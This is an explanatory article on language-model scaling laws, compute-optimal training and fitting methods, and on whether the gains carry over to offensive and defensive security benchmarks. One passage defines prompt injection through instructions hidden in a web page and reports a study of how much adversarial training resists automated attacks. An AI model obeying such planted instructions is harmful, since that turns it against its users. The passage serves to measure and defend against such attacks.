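# How AI model capability scales with training data, and whether the gains carry over to security tasks

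## Training data, compute, loss and the kinds of security task

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, adjusting it so that the fragments that actually came next become more probable. These predictions improve in a regular way as models grow, train on more text and use more computing power. Researchers describe this pattern with fitted equations called scaling laws. A developer can train a few small models, fit an equation to their results and estimate how a far more expensive model will perform before paying to train it.

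The curve describes text in general. Computer security is a narrower subject, but it matters because models now find flaws in software, write attack code and help defend networks. If security skill improves at the same rate as general ability, a forecast of general ability also predicts security skill, but if it improves faster, dangerous skills will arrive earlier than general test scores suggest.

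### Parameters, tokens and loss

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets, and their count, N, is the model's size. A model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and D is the number of tokens it reads in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web collection of 16.2 billion words, and later studies in the field followed its approach. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turned the collection into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

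Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token in text held back from training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. This is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so assigning every token the same probability would give a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the correct token, about 2,500 times what it would be if all tokens were equally likely.

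Developers use different tokenizers, so their losses per token can't be compared directly. Some therefore report loss per byte of text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model whose parameters anyone can download, reports loss this way.

### Compute

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A short argument from Kaplan and colleagues gives a good estimate of it. Running one token forward through the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost of the forward pass. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens

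C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For example, Reflection AI's report says its Beam model was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in the main training stage. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model in which most layers consist of 256 sub-networks, and only 8 of them process any given token. The compute estimate therefore uses only the roughly 23.4 billion parameters that are active at a time, which gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 501.3 billion would make the estimate about 21 times too high.

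D also needs careful interpretation, because it can count the same data more than once. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct, because the developers repeated some sources. Processing data a second time takes as much compute as the first, even if the model learns less from it.

The formula works well for Chinchilla, an older model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They aimed to match the compute used to train an earlier model, Gopher, which they estimated at 5.76 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, about 2% more. It is less reliable for models that process very long documents at once, because relating each token to all the earlier ones adds computation that grows with the length of the text. Li, Kudugunta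 and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, warn that 6ND may fail for inputs of 128,000 to a million tokens.

### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws: Li and colleagues found one in 45 of the 51 papers they surveyed. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the basic form as

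L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, A sets the height of the curve and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls towards the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining, or excess, loss by a fifth:

| Compute | Excess loss | Total loss | Logarithm of compute | Logarithm of excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 0 | 0.301 |
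| 10 | 1.60 | 3.10 | 1 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 2.78 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 2.52 | 3 | 0.010 |

The gains shrink from row to row, from 0.40 to 0.32 to 0.26, but the last two columns change in equal steps. Each time the logarithm of compute rises by 1, the logarithm of the excess loss falls by 0.097, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line with slope −α. Researchers plot scaling results on logarithmic axes because a straight line is easy to check and extend. The total loss, which includes the floor, would curve on the same axes.

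Exponents measured in practice are small. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplied its loss by 0.95. If that held indefinitely, halving the loss would take about 13 doublings, or a model some 9,000 times larger. Their equation had no floor, meaning a level below which loss cannot fall. Hoffmann and colleagues later used an equation with a floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as parameters increase and one that shrinks as training tokens increase.

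A straight line over the tested range may not continue beyond it, but that range can be wide. Reflection AI fitted a power law with a floor to small models and found that Beam matched the fit's prediction, over a range of four orders of magnitude of compute.

### The main training stage and what follows it

All of this describes the main stage, pretraining, in which the model only predicts the next token. In post-training, which follows, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Many developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training. Reflection AI used one to increase the amount of text Beam can take in at once to a million tokens.

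Post-training used to add little to the compute spent on pretraining, but Beam's largest reinforcement-learning run took more processor time than its pretraining. Pretraining used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, while the reinforcement-learning run used about 10,500 of the same type for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ does not include the reinforcement-learning run.

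Post-training complicates any link between scaling laws and test scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models that have only been pretrained with the best results that developers reached after post-training at the same compute. Pretrained models with more compute sometimes scored lower, but the top scores among post-trained models rose steadily with compute. Pretraining compute therefore seems to predict how well a model can score after post-training better than it predicts the model's score before. Security tests mostly use post-trained models, so a higher score may come from pretraining or post-training.

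### Six kinds of security task

Security work involves several skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a vulnerability (a weakness in software) from building an exploit (the input or program that takes advantage of it). *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) sorts a longer list of tests by type of task, and *CyberCertBench* (2026) covers the knowledge behind professional certificates. Together, these sources give six kinds of security task.

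| Kind of task | Example benchmark | What the model must do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | CyberCertBench | Answer questions of the sort that security certificates require | *CyberCertBench* |
| Finding vulnerabilities | SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in the code of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) | Epoch AI |
| Building exploits | ExploitGym | Turn the description of a real flaw into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choosing | Epoch AI |
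| Multi-step attacks on cyber ranges | The Last Ones | Work through a simulated network, one step after another, towards full takeover | Epoch AI |
| Detection and investigation | CTI-REALM | Read reports on attackers and write rules that spot them in system logs | Epoch AI |
| Writing secure code | CyberSecEval | Write code without introducing weaknesses | Siddik |

The distinction between the second and third kinds of task matters. Siddik cites an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known vulnerabilities when given a description of each, and 7% without one. Many benchmarks supply the description. Discovery on its own is poorly covered. In June 2026, the best models had saturated every test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knew of, meaning that they scored too near the maximum for the test to separate them. On SCONE-Bench,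 for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited every contract tested. SCONE-Bench also combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so a failure would not show which step went wrong.

Defence also has little benchmark coverage. Of the benchmarks that Epoch AI combines into its index of cyber ability, only CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence, so a rise in the index mostly reflects greater skill at attacking.

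Capture-the-flag is a format in which the solver retrieves a hidden string. It spans more than one kind of task in the table because retrieving the string usually involves both finding a weakness and using it.

Scores also depend on what counts as the maximum. Siddik reports that the best result on ExploitGym by July 2026 was 157 exploits out of 898 vulnerabilities, or 17%. But the benchmark's creators estimated for Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of those vulnerabilities allow the required attack. If 65% do, the 157 exploits are 27% of the possible maximum. Siddik also warns that these benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the tasks, the software around the model and the definition of success all differ. That warning applies equally to results within the table and outside it.

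The table leaves out a model's own resistance to attack because this is a property of the model, not a task it performs. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Reflection AI assesses Beam's offensive skill and its resistance to prompt injection separately. Resistance can have its own scaling law. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much extra training each model in the Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, needed before an automated attack on a spam-filtering task succeeded only 10% of the time. The extra compute grew roughly as N^0.6, where N is model size, so its share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The result is encouraging, but it covers one narrow task with small models and does not show whether the larger models were better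 at security work.

### One attempt or several

Models do not give the same output every time, so a score depends on how many tries they get. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Run the model n times on a task, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one success:

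pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c failures) ÷ (ways to choose k from all n attempts).

With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The shortcut 1 − 0.8³ gives 49%, and the 2021 paper shows that such shortcuts give estimates that are too low on average.

Extra attempts help less across a whole benchmark than on a single task. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for security work and tested it on a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The model scored 7.7% at pass@1 and 9.6% at pass@2. If every attempt at every challenge had an independent 7.7% chance of success, pass@2 would have been 14.8%. The model evidently succeeded mostly on the easier challenges and failed many others on both tries.

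Published results use very different values of k. Among the benchmarks that Epoch AI collects, the UK AI Security Institute's ranges use pass@1, SCONE-Bench uses pass@8, and OpenAI's internal ranges use pass@16. A high k is appropriate when an attacker can fail undetected and try again, but it overstates a model's ability when the first attempt has to work.

### Two questions that look like one

The claim that models get better at hacking as they scale can mean that additional general training raises security scores at all, or that it raises them as fast as it raises other scores. Evidence for the first is much easier to find. *CyberCertBench*, for instance, finds a strong positive correlation between the size of downloadable models and their accuracy on its questions, though newer models often match older ones many times their size. This result bears on whether security scores rise, but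 not on whether they rise as fast as other scores.

If a new model raises the score on a general programming test from 40% to 60% and on an exploit test from 5% to 10%, general progress has carried over to the security task. Whether it carried over at the same rate depends on how progress is measured. The exploit score gained fewer points but doubled, while the programming score rose by half. A measure based on how long the tasks take a human expert might give a third answer.

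In an early study, Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training collection. Loss was higher on this text by a roughly constant amount, but it fell at about the same rate as loss on the familiar text, so the gains from general training did carry over. They may not carry over to security tasks in the same way, because the test texts were ordinary writing and loss is an average over tokens. A model can predict most of an exploit well and still produce one that fails because of a single wrong address.

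Answering either question for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, would require their N, D and C as well as their security scores, but frontier developers do not publish N, D and C. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on disclosure and found training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. AI21 Labs disclosed a compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

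Outside estimates fill part of the gap. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI estimates compute from a developer's hardware or from a count of operations like the one above, and where neither is possible it infers compute from benchmark performance. Compute inferred from test scores cannot be used to show how test scores depend on compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that the estimates can be off by a factor of 30, nearly five doublings, and that almost none of the past year's leading models have an estimate.

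No published scaling law relates the training of frontier models to their skill at security. Researchers can isolate the effect of size or data by training models under controlled conditions, but only with models far smaller than those at the frontier. They can compare released models, but these differ in size, data, post-training and age all at once. Or they can track the best scores over time, which shows the overall pace of improvement but not how much each cause contributed.

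## How loss falls as parameters and data grow

### Learning curves before Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models on samples of the same dataset, roughly doubling the sample size each time, and looked for the best model at each size. They did this for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law once the sample was large enough for the model to do better than guessing. They expected the curve to flatten near a floor, though none of their real tasks reached that point.

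Theories at the time mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so halving the error would take four times or twice as much data, respectively. For predicting the next word, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.0656, which means halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data. Two quite different network designs had almost exactly the same exponent, so a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

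Kaplan and colleagues studied the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and fitted a separate power law for each of three quantities. Each law applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance.

| Quantity | When the law applies | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Ample data, and training continues until the model stops improving | 0.076 | 16% lower |
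| Tokens, D | Large model, and training stops before the model starts to memorise | 0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, C | Ample data, and the best model size for the budget | 0.050 | 11% lower |

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to trade parameters N against tokens D. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

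For a fixed compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a very large model and stopping early. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents, because extra data lowers the loss more than extra parameters do. But the data law describes a large model that trains on a small dataset for as long as that helps. When compute is fixed, it mattered more that larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. Developers followed the recommendation for about two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens.

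### The Chinchilla equation

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, credit Rosenfeld and colleagues with the first equation of this form, in 2019. They propose a more flexible one themselves, as does *Skaling* (2026), but the Chinchilla equation is still the usual starting point.

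E is the loss of an ideal predictor that has learned everything there is to learn about the text. Language is never fully predictable, so even this predictor would give the correct token a typical probability of only 18%.

A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. Even with perfect training, a model with N parameters can't capture every pattern in the text. Doubling N multiplies this term by 0.79.

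B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from making a finite number of adjustments to the model, based on a finite sample of text. Doubling D multiplies this term by 0.82. The equation assumes that the model reads each token once.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss. Their exponents look much larger than those of Kaplan and colleagues partly because they apply only to this part of the loss.

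The constants need more decimal places for calculation. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give them as E = 1.693, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation then gives

L = 1.693 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 = 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.920.

The same calculation for Gopher, and for Chinchilla with ten times the data, gives:

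| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.085 | 0.074 | 1.852 |

Ten times the data nearly halves the data term, which cuts the reducible loss by 30%, from 0.227 to 0.159. More than half of what remains is the size term of 0.085, which more data can't reduce. The total loss falls by only 3.6%, and the typical probability of the correct token rises from 14.7% to 15.7%. This last row is a long extrapolation, because 14 trillion tokens is 28 times the largest dataset used in the fit.

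The table shows that Gopher had too little training data for its number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this diagnosis by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with about the same compute and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. This comparison may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because its larger training set may have included more of the test passages. That was less of a concern on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

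### The compute-optimal split

The equation also gives the best split between parameters and tokens. Fixing the compute at C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β.

A larger N shrinks the second term and increases the third, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

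−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Substituting for D and solving for N gives the optimum:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the constants above, G is 1.30 and the exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. If compute grows tenfold, the optimal number of parameters therefore grows 2.9 times and the optimal number of tokens 3.5 times, a much more even split than the one Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

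For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the formula gives about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is larger because Hoffmann and colleagues also used two other methods, which find the best model size at each level of compute without fitting the full equation. These gave exponents very close to 0.5 for both parameters and tokens, and one of them put the best size for Gopher's budget at 67 billion parameters. The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter matches these two methods, while the equation with its published constants gives 59. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes those constants. With the refitted values that Pearce and Song list, the formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter.

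The rule seems to hold for code as well as prose. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on code from GitHub and found exponents of 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens.

The exact split matters less than the disagreement suggests, because loss changes very slowly near the optimum. With Chinchilla's compute, the equation predicts a loss of 1.917 for the optimal 41-billion-parameter model and 1.920 for Chinchilla.

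### Why the two studies gave different advice

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, designed for 131 billion tokens. When they measured a model after 10 billion tokens, the learning rate had barely begun to fall, so the loss was higher than a schedule of the right length would have given. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that they had used larger models, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow.

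Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation directly. They reproduced the older method with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected one thing at a time, in more than 900 training runs. The method's raw result had been an exponent of 0.88 for parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues reduced to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the number of tokens processed in each training step. Porian and colleagues started from the raw version. On a large dataset of web text, the exponent changed as follows:

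| Change to the method | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| None (reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and other training settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It makes up a larger share of smaller models, so leaving it out underestimated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Small models therefore looked even smaller than they were, and the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

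The warmup caused a similar distortion. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, longer than the ideal training run for some of the small ones. These models needed extra tokens to get through it, which inflated the optimal number of tokens at low compute and made that number seem to grow slowly as compute increased.

The fixed batch size was another problem for small models. Each step used about half a million tokens, so a short run had only a few hundred steps.

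Learning-rate decay, the cause first suspected, made little difference to the best split. Without any decay, the final row still matches the result of Hoffmann and colleagues. Decay does lower the loss, so it is worth using.

Pearce and Song reached part of the same answer with very little training. They used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial results for models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Like Kaplan's team, they left embeddings out of the parameter count. Embeddings are the tables that convert tokens, and their positions in the text, into numbers the network can process. By Pearce and Song's formula, they make up half of a model with 20 million parameters but less than 5% of one with a billion. The artificial results gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan's team published. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models as a check, and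 got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two papers agree that the way of counting was the largest cause and that decay was a minor one. Porian and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on the remaining causes, since they used about a thousand times as much compute and tested warmup separately. Their models were still much smaller than most of those behind the Chinchilla equation. For larger models, the best evidence is the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, along with a smaller test by Hoffmann and colleagues at 10²¹ operations. In that test, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, which was close to the size the earlier law recommended.

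All these distortions shrink as models grow, so a scaling law fitted to small models can match them closely and still be a poor guide to large ones.

### Training small models on far more data

The compute-optimal split minimises loss for a given amount of *training* compute. It doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations per token. A company whose model has millions of users therefore has good reason to make it smaller and train it for longer.

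Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's predicted loss from a model with only 8 billion parameters. The smaller size raises the size term to 0.178, so the data term has to fall to 0.050. According to the equation, that takes about 56 trillion tokens, or 7,000 per parameter. Training would need 4.6 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, but running the model would take about a ninth as much per token. The compute saved would offset the extra training after the model had processed about 17 trillion tokens. A model of this size could never reach a reducible loss below 0.178, however much data the developer used.

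In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of running the trained model to the Chinchilla equation. They concluded that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more data than the original rule suggests. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But equations fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra tokens at very high ratios, so the 8-billion-parameter model would probably need more than 56 trillion tokens.

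Small models have a greater advantage when a model will attempt the same task many times, because they use less compute per attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that training on more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio helps when a model will make many attempts, as in many security tests.

Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 models from their developers' reports. For standard models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Qwen2-0.5B is an extreme case. It has half a billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the Chinchilla amount, according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*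 (2026). The same paper notes that the supply of useful text limits how far developers can raise the ratio.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to place on this scale because the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on whether all parameters are counted or only the active ones. Reflection AI's Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter but only 47 per total parameter. The median in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* was 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

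According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dataset of models that anyone can download, training data per active parameter grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to August 2025.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that developers deliberately overtrain small and medium models, while the largest models in frontier families often remain near the compute-optimal point. The published examples fit this description. Epoch AI lists 26 tokens per parameter for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 and 96 for Qwen2-72B. Meta's Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies about 39 tokens per parameter. The ratio is unknown for frontier models whose developers publish neither the parameter count nor the token count.

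Model size has therefore become a poor guide to ability. A small model with enough training can match a larger one from a few years earlier. This may partly explain why newer models in *CyberCertBench* often match much larger, older ones on security questions, though better data and post-training could have the same effect.

### Why the curves are power laws

The most common explanation starts with the data. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. The skills needed to predict text may be distributed similarly. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.34), and a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the combined frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to n^(−0.34), so doubling the number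 of skills learned removes 21% of the remaining error. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the parameter count N, this gives the size term in the Chinchilla equation.

That argument works only if skills follow the right distribution, and nobody has a list of skills to check this against. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also questions how well such simplified models represent real language modelling. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead derives the scaling law from measurable properties of text, using the way vocabulary and information content grow with a text's length. It does not explain why the information content of language grows as a power law.

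A theory is more convincing if it predicts the exponent before anyone trains a model. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do this for the case where data is the limiting factor. They measure how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. These two measurements give the exponent, with nothing left to adjust. The predictions closely matched training runs on TinyStories (simple stories) and WikiText (text from Wikipedia). The theory doesn't cover the exponents for parameters or compute.

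An older group of theories treats training as approximation, in which a network with more parameters can follow a complicated function more closely. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that these theories explain the power law but not the plateau at low error.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents hardly depend on the details of the data and come instead from general features of language models, such as the softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. If so, changing the data or network design would move the curve up or down without changing its slope. That fits what Hestness and colleagues saw when they changed the network design. It is harder to reconcile with the results of Cagnetta and colleagues, who successfully predict exponents from the statistics of each dataset.

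The disagreement matters for specialised text such as exploit code. If the exponents are universal, the reducible loss on such text should fall at the same proportional rate as on other text, even if it starts higher. If they depend on the data, it could fall faster or more slowly, and finding out which would require measurement.

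## How scaling laws are fitted and checked

The constants in a scaling law are estimates from a limited number of training runs, and the method of estimation can change the advice that comes out. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways, and only the direct fit uses the full Chinchilla equation. The exponents were similar, but the stated uncertainty varied a lot:

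| Method | Exponent for parameters | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Parabolas at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Direct fit | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The intervals come from repeating each analysis on 100 random samples of the data.

### The lower envelope of training curves

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, with four runs at each size. The longest of the four was 16 times the length of the shortest, and each run had a learning-rate schedule matched to its length. Plotting every run's loss against compute gives a set of falling curves. A small model's curve drops early and levels off, while a larger model's curve drops later and goes lower, so the curves cross. The lower envelope of these curves is the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of compute.

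"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" identified the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had been trained on by then. Straight lines fitted to these points on logarithmic axes gave the exponents for how the best model size and token count grow with compute.

Losses measured partway through a run are misleadingly high, as they were in the study by Kaplan and colleagues. This probably did little harm here, because every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run. A bigger weakness is that the 1,500 points are not independent, since one run can supply many neighbouring points. A straight line may also be the wrong shape, because the best model size rose more slowly than the line at high compute. The method may therefore recommend models that are too large.

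### Parabolas at fixed compute

The second method is called IsoFLOP, after the floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used to measure C. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss was higher for the smallest models, which had too few parameters, and for the largest, which were trained on too few tokens, so plotting loss against the logarithm of model size gives a U-shaped curve. They fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted a straight line to the nine best sizes against compute on logarithmic axes.

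Czech and colleagues describe parabola fitting as arguably the most widely used of the three methods, with users including Meta and DeepSeek. They also show that it gives slightly wrong answers even on perfect data, because the loss curve is not a parabola. One side is steeper than the other unless the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the excess over the minimum loss is about a tenth larger for a model 16 times too small than for one 16 times too large. A parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point shifts towards the gentler slope.

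Czech and colleagues measured the effect on noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla equation. The method underestimated the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ operations by 5.1% when the models ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size. The error was 0.3% when they stayed within a factor of two of the best size. When one exponent in the equation was three times the other, the error with the wide range was 23%.

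Researchers also have to guess which model size will give the lowest loss at each compute budget before they train anything, so the sizes they test may fall mostly on one side of it. If the tested range is off-centre by the same factor at every budget, the fitted exponent is still right, but every estimate of the best size is off by a constant factor. If that factor grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further the fit is extrapolated. The published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek all show signs of off-centre ranges.

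To estimate the cost, Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 results off Meta's published plot. For the compute used on the 405-billion-parameter model, fitting parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit did. If the direct fit is right, training on the higher count would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is small because loss changes slowly near the optimum. Most of the waste came from the layout of the experiment, and the two methods nearly agreed once Czech and colleagues removed badly centred points and compute budgets without a clear minimum.

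### Fitting the whole equation directly

The direct fit searches for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring the equation closest to the final losses of all the runs. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, so that a 1% error counts the same at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 4. They scored each difference with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few bad runs would not have too much influence on the fit. They set the threshold between small and large errors at 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss.

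Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the constants with an algorithm called L-BFGS, which adjusts them step by step using the slope of the total error and an estimate of its curvature. The algorithm can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest one, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

Restarting the search many times doesn't solve every problem, because quite different constants can fit almost equally well. In an example from Czech and colleagues, the total error curved 3.5 × 10¹¹ times more sharply in the steepest direction than in the flattest. Changing α or β affected the error a lot, but changing A or B hardly affected it, so a search can easily stop before it finds the best values of A and B.

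Their remedy relies on the equation being linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed, so ordinary least squares gives the best values of those three exactly. The search then covers only two numbers, and the ratio of curvatures falls to about 11. They tested the methods on artificial data with noise, very unequal exponents and poor centring. The worst error in the exponent for parameters was 716% with parabolas, 296% with a direct fit from one random start, 44% with the safeguards of Hoffmann and colleagues, and 34% with the two-number search. The conditions were deliberately hard, but the worst case matters because a research team usually runs its study only once.

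### The error in the original Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the direct fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Lacking the original data, they recovered 245 runs from a published plot, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. This gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five extreme runs with very little data per parameter and refitted the equation to the other 240:

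| Constant | Published | Refitted | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
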